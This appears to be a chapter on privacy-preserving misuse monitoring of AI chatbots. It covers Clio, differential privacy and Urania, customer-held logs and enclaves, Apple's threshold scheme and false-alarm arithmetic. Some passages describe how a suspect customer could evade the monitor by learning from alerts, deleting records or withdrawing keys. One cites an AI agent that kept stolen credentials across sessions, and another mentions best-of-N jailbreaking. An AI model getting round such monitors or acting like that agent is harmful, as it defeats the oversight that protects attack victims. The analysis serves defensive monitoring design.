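A provider also wants to know about kinds of misuse that it hasn't thought of, and no classifier or policy can list those in advance. In December 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, which sorts large numbers of conversations by subject and shows staff a description of each group. The company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin and colleagues describe a process with these steps:

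1. **Sampling.** Clio takes a random sample of conversations. Staff can first have a model pick out the relevant ones. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, they selected conversations about politics and voting.
2. **Extracting attributes.** A small Claude model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted and in which language. It describes the request in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
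3. **Clustering.** Another program turns each description into a list of 768 numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of groups. It places a center for each group, assigns every description to its nearest center, moves each center to the middle of its group, and repeats.
4. **Minimum group sizes.** Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. One person who discusses the same rare illness a hundred times doesn't become a topic.
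5. **Summaries.** A larger Claude model reads about 50 descriptions from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It writes a name and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
6. **Privacy check.** A model grades each summary from 1, which means that it could identify an individual, to 5, which means that it contains nothing specific. Clio removes the ones that fail.

Clio then arranges the groups into broader categories so that staff can browse them. In one conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, a user asked how to make a father in a modified version of Minecraft. The description of the conversation mentioned the father and the game, but its group was named "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design." Anthropic estimated that processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

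#### How accurate Clio is

Anthropic's staff checked the individual steps by hand. They read 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of Claude's descriptions accurate. Most of the errors involved long conversations on several topics, where Claude left out some of the topics. They also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

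To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did nearly as well in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful conversations and partly to overlap between the topics. The 84% figure is more relevant to misuse monitoring, though real conversations are probably messier than the ones Claude wrote for the test.

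These tests measured whether Clio recognizes what a conversation is about. Anthropic's 2026 appendix says they don't show how well Clio judges behavior or emotions. It adds that group names tend to make misuse sound worse than it was, partly because the instructions slightly favor names that clearly describe harm. For example, a group name can describe legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice." Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. So a group called "plan cyberattacks" with 500 conversations gives staff a reason to look closer, but it doesn't mean 500 people planned cyberattacks.

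Such mistakes are harder to notice when privacy rules keep people from reading the conversations. Anthropic saw this in 2026 when it let three outside research groups design studies with the tool. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read everything. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

#### How private Clio is

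For the privacy test, Anthropic ran an automated grader on a sample of 5,000 conversations, using the same scale from 1 to 5 and counting grades of 1 and 2 as private information. The grader found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the descriptions, and none of the group summaries, which are all that most staff can see. Because the grader was a language model, Anthropic also tested it on 1,237 examples with known answers, and it got 98% right.

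Privacy researchers at Imperial College London have also tested Clio. They had two weeks to try to identify people from the summaries that Anthropic planned to publish from the 2026 studies. They couldn't identify anyone, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic says it will substantially raise the minimum group sizes in future studies.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, got a more worrying result when they attacked a local copy of Clio running on Claude models. They recovered the disease from 26% of artificial medical chats in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, but from only 2% in a dataset of 100,000. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but impractical against the real system. Annamalai and colleagues reply that exposing even a few people is a serious breach, and that only a mathematical guarantee would settle the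 matter.

#### Going from a group back to an account

Most of these protections don't apply when Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse. Safety runs omit the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says that only a small number of authorized staff can see its results. The Imperial College audit didn't cover this version, since the researchers saw only summaries meant for publication.

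Staff may trace a group to its accounts when the group suggests a likely violation of Anthropic's rules. A few designated members of the safety team then read the relevant conversations in a secure environment. When Anthropic introduced Clio, it didn't ban anyone automatically based on a group, because a group can contain innocent users. When Anthropic finds misuse during a research run, it passes the summaries to the safety team.

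In September 2024 this process exposed a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. The accounts repeatedly asked for keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the safety team investigated the accounts and removed them. Clio also found accounts that were reselling access to Claude against Anthropic's rules. It revealed mistakes by Anthropic's other classifiers too, which had been flagging people who wanted help with their résumés.

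Clio protects users differently in research and in safety work. In research, it is meant to prevent anyone from learning about an individual. In safety work, it reduces the number of conversations that people read, but they still read some. A provider that describes its monitor as privacy-preserving should specify which of these protections it means.

### Differential privacy

When Clio is used for research, its privacy protection depends on language models following instructions, and nobody can test every case. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal about any one record.

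Take two datasets, x and x′, which are identical except that one contains a conversation that the other lacks. Let M be a procedure that processes a dataset and adds some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Including a conversation can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where e is about 2.718. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about the conversation from the result. The term δ allows for an exception to this limit, and designers usually make δ tiny.

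Suppose a provider wants to publish how many conversations last week were about bankruptcy. The true number is 41 with Maria's conversation and 40 without it. Before publishing, the provider adds random noise to the count. The noise is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, with the probability continuing to halve at each step.

| Published number | Probability with Maria's conversation | Probability without it |
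|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| 40 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 41 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 42 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

In each row, one probability is exactly twice the other, so e^ε is 2, ε is about 0.69, and δ is 0. If Maria's neighbor thought there was a 50% chance that she had asked about bankruptcy, the published number could raise this to at most 67%, even if the neighbor knew about all the other conversations. The published number is still useful to the public because the noise changes it by only a little over 1 on average.

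#### What Urania gives up

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this guarantee to summaries of chatbot conversations. The researchers, most of them at Google, wanted a system like Clio that would stay private even if a language model ignored its instructions. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a Google study of image generation, describes Urania among its methods. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer system, uses Urania as a baseline.

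Urania also starts by describing each conversation and turning the description into numbers, but then adds noise at several points. It uses a noisy version of k-means to find the centers of the groups. It counts the conversations in each group, adds noise to the count, and skips the group if the result is too low. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones. Finally, a language model writes a summary from those keywords alone.

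This last model never sees a conversation, so it can't leak one. The model that picks the keywords does see conversations, but it can only choose from the list, and the noise hides the effect of any single choice. Relying on keywords also limits the summaries, which can't mention anything the keywords don't suggest.

Each stage weakens the privacy guarantee, and the total ε is the sum of the values for each stage. Liu and colleagues tested several settings on a public dataset of conversations, measuring how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries.

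| Total ε for grouping, group sizes and keywords | Largest allowed factor, e^ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| 16 | About 8.9 million | 72% |
| 13 | About 440,000 | 46% |
| 7 | About 1,100 | 27% |
| 4 | About 55 | 8% |

Choosing the keyword list used another 1 unit of the privacy budget, so the guarantee is somewhat weaker than the table suggests. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to about 300 at the strictest.

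The tradeoff between privacy and coverage looks bad. When Urania covers most of the topics, the formula allows one conversation to make a result millions of times more likely, which is hardly a guarantee. When the guarantee is fairly strong, more than nine-tenths of the topics disappear. In practice Urania probably leaks much less than the formula permits, since the formula covers the worst possible case. The researchers' own attack was also less successful against Urania than against the simplified Clio.

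A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's surviving summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of cases, perhaps because the keywords kept them focused. But when the judge scored each summary separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both types averaged below 1.4. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. Noise affects small groups the most, so rare forms of misuse may well be among the first to disappear.

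Urania's guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. In the bankruptcy example, a single conversation could change the probability of a result by up to a factor of 2. If Maria had 20 conversations about bankruptcy, the limit for all of them together would be a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Protecting all her conversations together would take much more noise, or a cap on how many of them the system uses. Liu and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

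#### Why the guarantee can't find one offender

The formula that protects Maria would also protect someone who asked for help with a bomb. Suppose the provider wants an alarm that goes off 90% of the time when the dataset contains a bomb-making conversation. With e^ε = 2 and δ = 0, the alarm must also go off at least 45% of the time on the same dataset without that conversation, so staff would learn very little from it. If the provider instead wants at most one false alarm per thousand datasets, it can catch at most two real cases per thousand.

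A good detector, by contrast, must respond strongly to a single conversation. An alarm that goes off 90% of the time with the conversation and 0.1% of the time without it has a ratio of 900 to 1, which requires an ε of at least 6.8. At that level, the system reveals almost for certain whether the conversation was there, which is what an alarm is meant to do. Better algorithms might reduce the number of topics that Urania loses, but they can't remove this conflict, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy.

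Clio has a milder version of the same problem. Its minimum group sizes hide individuals, so Anthropic removes these minimums for safety runs. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it identifies patterns across many conversations.

Population-level tools can still help catch offenders indirectly. If such a tool shows that a new type of fraud is spreading, the provider can write a policy or train a classifier for it and then check individual requests. The provider can also publish differentially private counts of each type of misuse. The privacy guarantee would cover those counts but not the classifier's checks of individual requests.

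## Choosing who stores the records and who can open them

A monitor that compares weeks of requests needs someone to keep the text for that long. Whoever keeps it might read it, lose it to a thief or have to hand it to a court. They also have the evidence when a user disputes a flag.

AI companies have introduced or proposed four arrangements. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, the company or its cloud partner stores the conversations. Under Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores them and automated software checks them there. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works much the same way, but OpenAI also gets a short version of each alert. For ChatGPT, OpenAI plans to encrypt conversations with keys on the user's own device.

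| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing | Encryption on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | With Anthropic or the cloud company that offers Claude | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's | Not announced |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the cloud company, though eligible customers can use their own | The customer | The customer | The user |
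| What the provider's staff learn from a flag | Potentially the whole conversation | No conversation content | Category and severity | Usually nothing, but potentially the conversation in the most serious cases |
| Who reviews the flag | A small group of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | Software, then a small team for the most serious cases |
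| What happens on appeal | Reviewers can check the stored conversation | The customer has the evidence and would have to share it | The customer can choose to share evidence | Not announced |

### Storage by the provider

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological weapons work, and Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved partners. The rule applies to models whose abilities create elevated risk if misused, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. There were six such models by November 9, when Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

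Anthropic wants to catch both attacks that unfold over many requests and thieves who use a business customer's stolen credentials. If a thief uses a bank's password, the requests appear to come from the bank until someone compares them with the bank's usual traffic.

The access controls are fairly strict. Anthropic logs every time a reviewer opens a conversation, and reviewers can't suppress or change the log. It deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged content for up to two years, about 24 times as long as the rest. A false alarm can therefore reduce a user's privacy more than the 30-day rule does.

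When customers use Claude through a cloud company, that company may keep the records instead of Anthropic. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers through its Bedrock service. AWS says in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it stores all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and doesn't share it with Anthropic. AWS staff may review what a classifier flags.

For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This exposes far fewer conversations, but it misses attacks made up of requests that each look harmless.

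#### How customers reacted

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied Anthropic's data retention policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The Free Press Journal pointed out that Microsoft was offering the same model to its business customers at the time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the questions.

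Companies in regulated industries had more ordinary reasons to object. When a bank lets a new vendor hold sensitive data, it has to notify its own customers and update contracts. Some rules also limit who may see certain documents, such as privileged legal material or reports on the safety of a drug. If those rules bar Anthropic's reviewers from looking, a promise that the reviewers will be few and careful doesn't help.

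On June 12, within days of the two new models' arrival on Bedrock, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to cut them off because of a US export control directive. The models later came back. Some teams had already turned on data sharing for a whole account to use them, and InfoQ advised these teams to restore the zero-retention default with a policy that blocks data sharing.

A court can also order a company that stores conversations to keep them longer than it promised. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased, for a copyright suit by The New York Times. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data.

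### Storage by the customer

Anthropic announced its alternative on September 1, 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 companies helped design it. They included eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the eight had worked out who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

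The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account and encrypts it with its own keys. Prompts and answers go there and stay for 30 days, as Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no copy after the transfer. Monitoring software scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials.

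Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the software creates a "Safety Case" when it finds something. The customer's security team can collect the case from its storage or through an API. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records. This division makes sense even within one company, because many analysts can handle the alerts while only a few have access to the text.

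Who runs the detector depends on where the customer bought access. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs it and the data never leaves that company's environment. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped with the design, describes an arrangement in which the bank keeps the logs and keys while Anthropic runs the detector. In both cases, the software must be able to read the text, but neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can.

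Customers have to turn on customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately. A company that moves its logs to its own account but leaves the other two off would have less protection than it might expect from the announcement. Anthropic charges nothing extra, but the customer has to pay its cloud company to store and move the data, and pay people to investigate the alerts.

The rollout began on November 23, 2026, nearly three months after the announcement, as a public beta for eligible organizations. Microsoft's cloud service, Foundry, wasn't ready yet. Anthropic has meanwhile let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse, and AWS's version runs through December 31.

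The temporary arrangement suggests Anthropic can tolerate a gap in its monitoring for some customers. In June it insisted on keeping 30 days of text from everyone who used these models, but by September it was willing to go without the text for companies it considered eligible. Presumably it thinks a known bank is less likely to attack someone than an unknown customer. But a thief with the bank's credentials would benefit from the same gap, and Anthropic had cited stolen credentials as a reason to keep the text.

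### OpenAI's version

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on August 19, 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Customers with zero data retention keep the text on infrastructure they control. OpenAI was then still developing the option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys.

The main difference from Anthropic's design is that OpenAI receives the short version of each alert and can act against the account because of it. According to Anthropic's announcement, flags go directly to the customer, but it doesn't specify what Anthropic's staff learn from them or when they would act. OpenAI's approach reveals slightly more about the customer, but it lets OpenAI respond when the customer does nothing.

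CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research on how Anthropic and OpenAI differed in August. He thought Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. A week later, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, at least for customers who qualify.

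OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper at the same time. The white paper doesn't seem to have appeared, though OpenAI's API documentation now lists the system as an option. It is unclear how many customers use it. Gogia thought the design was entirely feasible and that the hard part was verifying it, which is even harder without a white paper.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* made a similar complaint about both companies in September. A provider's own software has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever the text is stored, and neither company had explained how it would do this without giving its staff access. The most likely solution is to run the software in an enclave.

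### How software can read what staff can't

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a computer where software can process data that the computer's operator can't read. Engineers call the general approach confidential computing. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists it among the technologies that could support safety checks without people routinely accessing the data. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Private Safety Processing works this way, so the steps below describe how such a system would typically work.

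Take the security firm whose AI agent strayed from a client's payroll server into a supplier's network. The record of that session would go through these steps:

1. **Encryption.** The provider's system creates a random key and encrypts the prompts and answers with it. It then encrypts that key with a master key, which the security firm controls, and erases the unencrypted copy.
2. **Storage.** The encrypted record and the encrypted key go into storage together. To anyone without the master key, both look like random characters.
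3. **Starting the enclave.** When it's time to check the record, the monitoring software starts in an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks every other program from reading it, including the operating system. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.
4. **Identifying the software.** The processor signs a statement of which software is running in the enclave. The firm's key service compares this with the version that the firm approved.
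5. **Releasing the key.** If they match, the key service decrypts the record's key and sends it in a form that only this enclave can open.
6. **Reading.** The software decrypts the session, along with the firm's other sessions from the past 30 days. It finds a login to a machine that isn't on the client's signed list.
7. **Output.** The enclave sends the provider a label, "network intrusion, high," with an account number and a time. It encrypts a fuller alert for the firm's security staff and erases the text from its memory.

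The provider's staff can start the enclave, stop it or refuse to run it, but they can't look inside. If they change the software, the statement in step 4 also changes, and the key service won't release the key.

#### What the hardware leaves open

The hardware controls who can read the enclave's memory, but the software in the enclave determines what gets sent out. If the software can report only one of five categories at one of three severity levels, or no flag, there are 16 possible outputs, so each check reveals at most 4 bits of information about the text. If it could also add a free-text comment, that comment could contain the whole conversation. Customers should therefore check the output format as carefully as the encryption.

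Even short labels can reveal a lot about a record if an operator runs many detectors on it. Running 1,000 different detectors could extract up to 4,000 bits, enough for about 500 characters of ordinary text. A limit on the number of checks, like the query budget that Drexler suggests for investigators, would prevent this.

Software updates are harder. Attackers change their methods, so the provider will want to update the detector often, and the customer must approve every new version. A customer that reviews each version may spend weeks running an outdated detector, while one that approves them all automatically is back to trusting the provider. Tetali lists updates among the unsolved challenges, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw trust boundaries.

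Enclaves are also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves, using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server. Most hackers don't have that access, but the company that owns the data center does, and it is the party the customer wanted to keep out. An enclave therefore probably protects well against a curious employee but less well against a determined owner.

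Running the monitor in an enclave protects only the monitor's copy of the text. The model also has to read the prompt to answer it, and unless the model runs in an enclave too, its copy passes through the provider's ordinary computers. Zero data retention still depends on the provider deleting that copy.

### When the customer is the suspect

Sending the flag to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If someone steals a bank's credentials, the bank will want to know at once, and it can cancel them faster than Anthropic could. It also works when an employee misuses the company's account, as long as the flag goes to someone else at the company.

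The difficult case is a customer who is the attacker. A front company that gets the full alert learns which of its activities the monitor noticed and can change its methods. The company controls the stored text and may be able to delete or alter it. It could also withdraw the key, which would stop the monitor from reading anything.

Some protections remain. Both companies still check every customer's requests as they arrive. OpenAI sees each alert's category and severity, so it can close an account that keeps producing severe alerts, whatever the customer says about them. Neither company offers the arrangement to everyone, so an attacker would have to pass as an eligible organization. A provider could also refuse to serve a customer whose records it can no longer scan. The contract should include this condition, because otherwise a customer could easily avoid monitoring by withdrawing the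 key.

Screening customers is probably the most important of these protections, but it can put small, new firms at a disadvantage. Large banks and well-known technology companies will qualify easily, while a new firm with five employees may not. To use the same model, the new firm then has to let the provider store its records, even if its work is just as confidential.

Separate storage also makes it harder to catch attackers who spread their work over several customers' accounts. Anthropic's September threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The monitor can find such an operation in one customer's records if it all runs through one account, but if the attackers use accounts at five companies, the records are in five places under five sets of keys. The provider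 could compare the labels from all five, but five alerts for "network intrusion, high" don't show that the same people are responsible. To compare the text, the provider would need permission from all five companies.

### Clearing an innocent customer

A provider that can't read a conversation can't tell when a flag on it is wrong. The security firm in the example might get a severe alert for work its client had authorized. Under the 30-day rule, an approved reviewer could open the transcript and find the authorization. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has only the label until the firm decides to share something.

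OpenAI presents sharing as the customer's choice, but customers aren't entirely free to refuse if refusing means losing their account. A law firm may have no right to share a client's documents. AWS says it may suspend customers who don't respond when it emails them about a suspected violation.

Sharing less than the whole transcript would often be enough. The security firm could send the client's signed list and the few commands that triggered the alert, with the names removed. The provider could also run a different detector on the same records in the enclave and see only whether the result is the same. Neither method is as good as having an experienced person read the session, but either could correct many mistakes without exposing much data.

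Gogia thinks zero data retention only moves the work of investigation to the customer. Anthropic's customers asked for this because their own staff already have clearance to see the material. A bank with a large security department can probably handle the extra alerts, but a startup whose AI product has thousands of users may have only one engineer who checks alerts once a week.

The provider also loses a source of corrections. Its own reviewers would see which kinds of harmless work set off the detector, but when customers do the reviewing, the provider learns only about the mistakes they report. A simple form for marking an alert as false, which sends back one word and no content, would recover much of this information. The provider should ask a sample of customers about all of their alerts, because voluntary reports would overrepresent the errors that annoyed people.

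### Images that providers have to keep

Images of child sexual abuse are an exception to all of this. OpenAI has a legal duty to report them, so it keeps and reviews flagged images even for customers with zero data retention. AWS may also store and review a flagged image, but only to determine whether it is child abuse material, and may report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

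Few customers will object to the exception itself, but the system then needs a way to send content to the provider's staff, and customers have to trust that nothing else is sent the same way. The safest design would probably keep this path in a separate program that handles only images and has its own log. Customers could then check that the program for text conversations has no such path.

### Consumer accounts and encryption on the device

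These business arrangements don't cover ordinary ChatGPT users. Private Safety Processing is for eligible enterprise and API customers, and Axios reports that the data settings for the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans have not changed. Anthropic's consumer plans also still keep conversations. Someone who asks about an illness through a personal account therefore gets less protection than a hospital employee who asks the same question through the hospital's account.

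Having customers store their own records wouldn't work well for individuals. Most people have no cloud account for logs and no security team, and if a user were committing fraud, the alert would go to that user.

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was developing features to keep user data private even from its own employees. There would be exceptions. Automated systems would look for serious misuse, and a person might review the most critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life or a massive cyberattack. In November 2025, during its dispute with The New York Times over access to users' chats, OpenAI put client-side encryption for ChatGPT on its long-term roadmap. With client-side encryption, the user's phone or computer encrypts the messages and holds the key. OpenAI hasn't published a design or a date.

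Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal have encrypted messages on the device for years, but their servers only pass the messages along. ChatGPT has to read a message to answer it. OpenAI could deal with this in a few ways:

- It could encrypt only the stored history. The model would read each message normally, and the server would then keep a copy that only the user's device can open. This is the easiest option, and it protects old conversations from thieves and courts but does nothing for a message while the model is working on it.
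- It could run the model in an enclave. The device would encrypt each message for the enclave, so no employee could read it at any point. OpenAI would need to do this for a service with hundreds of millions of users.
- It could run the model on the device. Nothing would have to leave the phone, but only small models fit on a phone, and they are much less capable.

Each option needs a different monitor. With an encrypted history, a classifier can check each message as it arrives, but it can't go back to last week's messages unless the user's device supplies the key. A monitor in an enclave could keep its own key for 30 days and compare messages over that time. If the model runs on the phone, the monitor also has to run there, on a device owned by the person it monitors.

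The exceptions are the hardest part to reconcile with encryption. For a person at OpenAI to read a conversation about a planned murder, the software must be able to decrypt it without the user's agreement. Users will want to know exactly which cases allow this. Apple once designed a system that used cryptography to enforce part of the condition for releasing content.

### Apple's threshold

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among the photos that iPhone users uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. Apple wanted to learn nothing about a user with only a few matches, since a few could be mistakes. It worked like this:

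1. Before uploading a photo, the phone computed a perceptual fingerprint and combined it with a disguised list of fingerprints of known images. The cryptography kept the phone from learning whether the photo matched.
2. The phone attached a "safety voucher" to the photo. The voucher contained a low-resolution copy of the photo, which the phone had encrypted with a secret key for the account, and one share of that key. An outer layer of encryption covered both.
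3. Apple's server could remove the outer layer only if the photo matched the list. Each match gave it one share of the key.
4. With too few shares, the server couldn't work out the key, and the low-resolution copies stayed unreadable. Apple planned to start with a threshold of about 30 matches.
5. Once it had enough shares, the server could compute the key and open the vouchers of the matching photos. It still couldn't open the others.
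6. A person at Apple would look at the low-resolution copies. If they confirmed the match, Apple would disable the account and send a report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The user could appeal.

Phones would also occasionally produce fake matches, which contained no useful share. These kept Apple from counting a user's real matches before the threshold.

#### How the shares work

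The method for dividing the key is called secret sharing, and Adi Shamir published the standard version in 1979. Suppose the threshold is three and the secret key is the number 7. The phone picks a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, for example:

f(x) = 7 + 2x + x²

Each share is one point on the curve. The first three are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 15 and f(3) = 22. Only one curve of this type passes through any three given points, so someone with three shares can work backwards to the secret. For these points the calculation is:

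f(0) = 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3) = 30 − 45 + 22 = 7

Someone with only the first two shares can't work out the secret, because every possible secret fits them equally well. If the secret were 8, the third share would be 23, and if it were 100, the third share would be 115. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of the shares doesn't reveal anything about the secret either. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve with powers of x up to 29.

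This is a stronger protection than a rule that staff may look only after 30 matches, because an employee can break a rule or a manager can change it. With only 29 shares, nobody at Apple could compute the key.

The threshold also made false accusations very unlikely. Apple estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. Apple postponed the system in September 2021, after protests from security researchers and privacy groups, and abandoned it in December 2022. The secret sharing was sound, and the protests were mostly about phones searching their owners' files and about other material governments might want added to the list.

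#### Using a threshold for conversations

An AI provider could copy the idea by having the enclave release one share of an account's key with each flag. After ten flags, say, the provider could open the ten flagged conversations and nothing else. This would suit best-of-N jailbreaking, which involves hundreds of similar requests. It would work badly for a detailed murder plan, which someone should read after the first flag. So the provider would need different thresholds for different kinds of harm, including a threshold of one for the worst.

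Repeated flags are also weaker evidence here than they were for Apple. False matches between photos are mostly accidental, so 30 in one account are extremely improbable. But a conversation classifier repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same innocent person. The security firm's agent could produce ten intrusion flags in an afternoon, all for authorized work. Requiring flags on several separate days, or several different kinds of evidence, would help somewhat.

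Secret sharing has another use that may be more valuable for business customers. The system could split the key to each flagged conversation's record among the customer, the provider and an independent reviewer, so that any two of them could open the record together but none could open it alone. An innocent customer could clear its name by opening the record with the reviewer, without showing the text to the provider. If a suspected customer refused to cooperate, the provider and the reviewer could open the record without the customer.

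The banks that helped design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards might well reject this arrangement, because they wanted sole control of their keys. A reviewer with access to several banks' flagged records would also be an attractive target for thieves. But a provider could reasonably require the arrangement for customers it knows little about, who would otherwise have to let the provider store everything.

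## Setting the alarm threshold and handling false alarms

Detectors that judge conversations make far more mistakes than Apple's photo matching did. Most of them give each conversation a score and flag those that score above a threshold chosen by the provider. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users. If the misuse is rare, the flagged users who are innocent can easily outnumber those who are guilty.

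### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real misuse, depends on three numbers:

- the base rate b, the share of all conversations that are real misuse
- the detection rate d, the share of real misuse that the detector flags
- the false positive rate f, the share of innocent conversations that it flags

A randomly chosen conversation has a probability of b × d of being misuse that the detector flags, and a probability of (1 − b) × f of being an innocent conversation that it flags. So:

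precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations, and 1,000 of them are serious misuse. Its detector catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It therefore makes 950 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 950 / 100,950, or about 0.9%.

If staff read every flagged conversation, they would open about 101,000 private conversations and still miss 50 real cases. At five minutes per conversation, this would take one person more than four years of full-time work.

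A flag is strong evidence of misuse, because it multiplies the odds that a conversation was misuse by d / f, which is 950. But those odds were only about 1 to 100,000 before the flag, so the user is still almost certainly innocent. With the same error rates, precision would be 49% for spam that made up one conversation in 1,000, and 0.1% for weapons work that made up one in a million. A provider therefore can't assume that a detector that works well for a common kind of misuse will work well for a rare one.

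#### Adding a second check

The provider could run a second automated check on the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. If this check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones, it multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by another 90, and nearly half of the remaining flags are correct.

That calculation assumes that the two checks make errors independently. If the same kinds of innocent text tend to trigger both, the second might keep 20% of the first check's false flags instead of 1%.

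| | First detector only | With a second check that errs independently | With a second check that often repeats the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 950 | 855 | 855 |
| Real cases missed | 50 | 145 | 145 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 | About 20,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 46% | 4% |
| Private conversations opened if staff read every flag | About 101,000 | About 1,900 | About 20,900 |

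Both versions of the second check miss 95 more real cases than the first detector. In return, the independent check keeps about 99,000 innocent conversations closed, which seems a good trade for most kinds of misuse. The other version protects fewer people.

The second check is likely to repeat the first one's errors when both read the same text. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a nurse poisons a patient, and the first classifier flags it because of the drug and the dose. A larger model that reads the same scene may flag it for the same reason. Anthropic's probe and its second classifier tend to make different mistakes, but other pairs may not. A provider can test a pair by running both checks on conversations that people have already judged innocent, such as ones from a public collection, and counting how many of the first check's false alarms the second repeats.

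A check that uses new information, such as the signed list of machines in the security firm's case, is more likely to err independently.

#### The father whose photos Google reported

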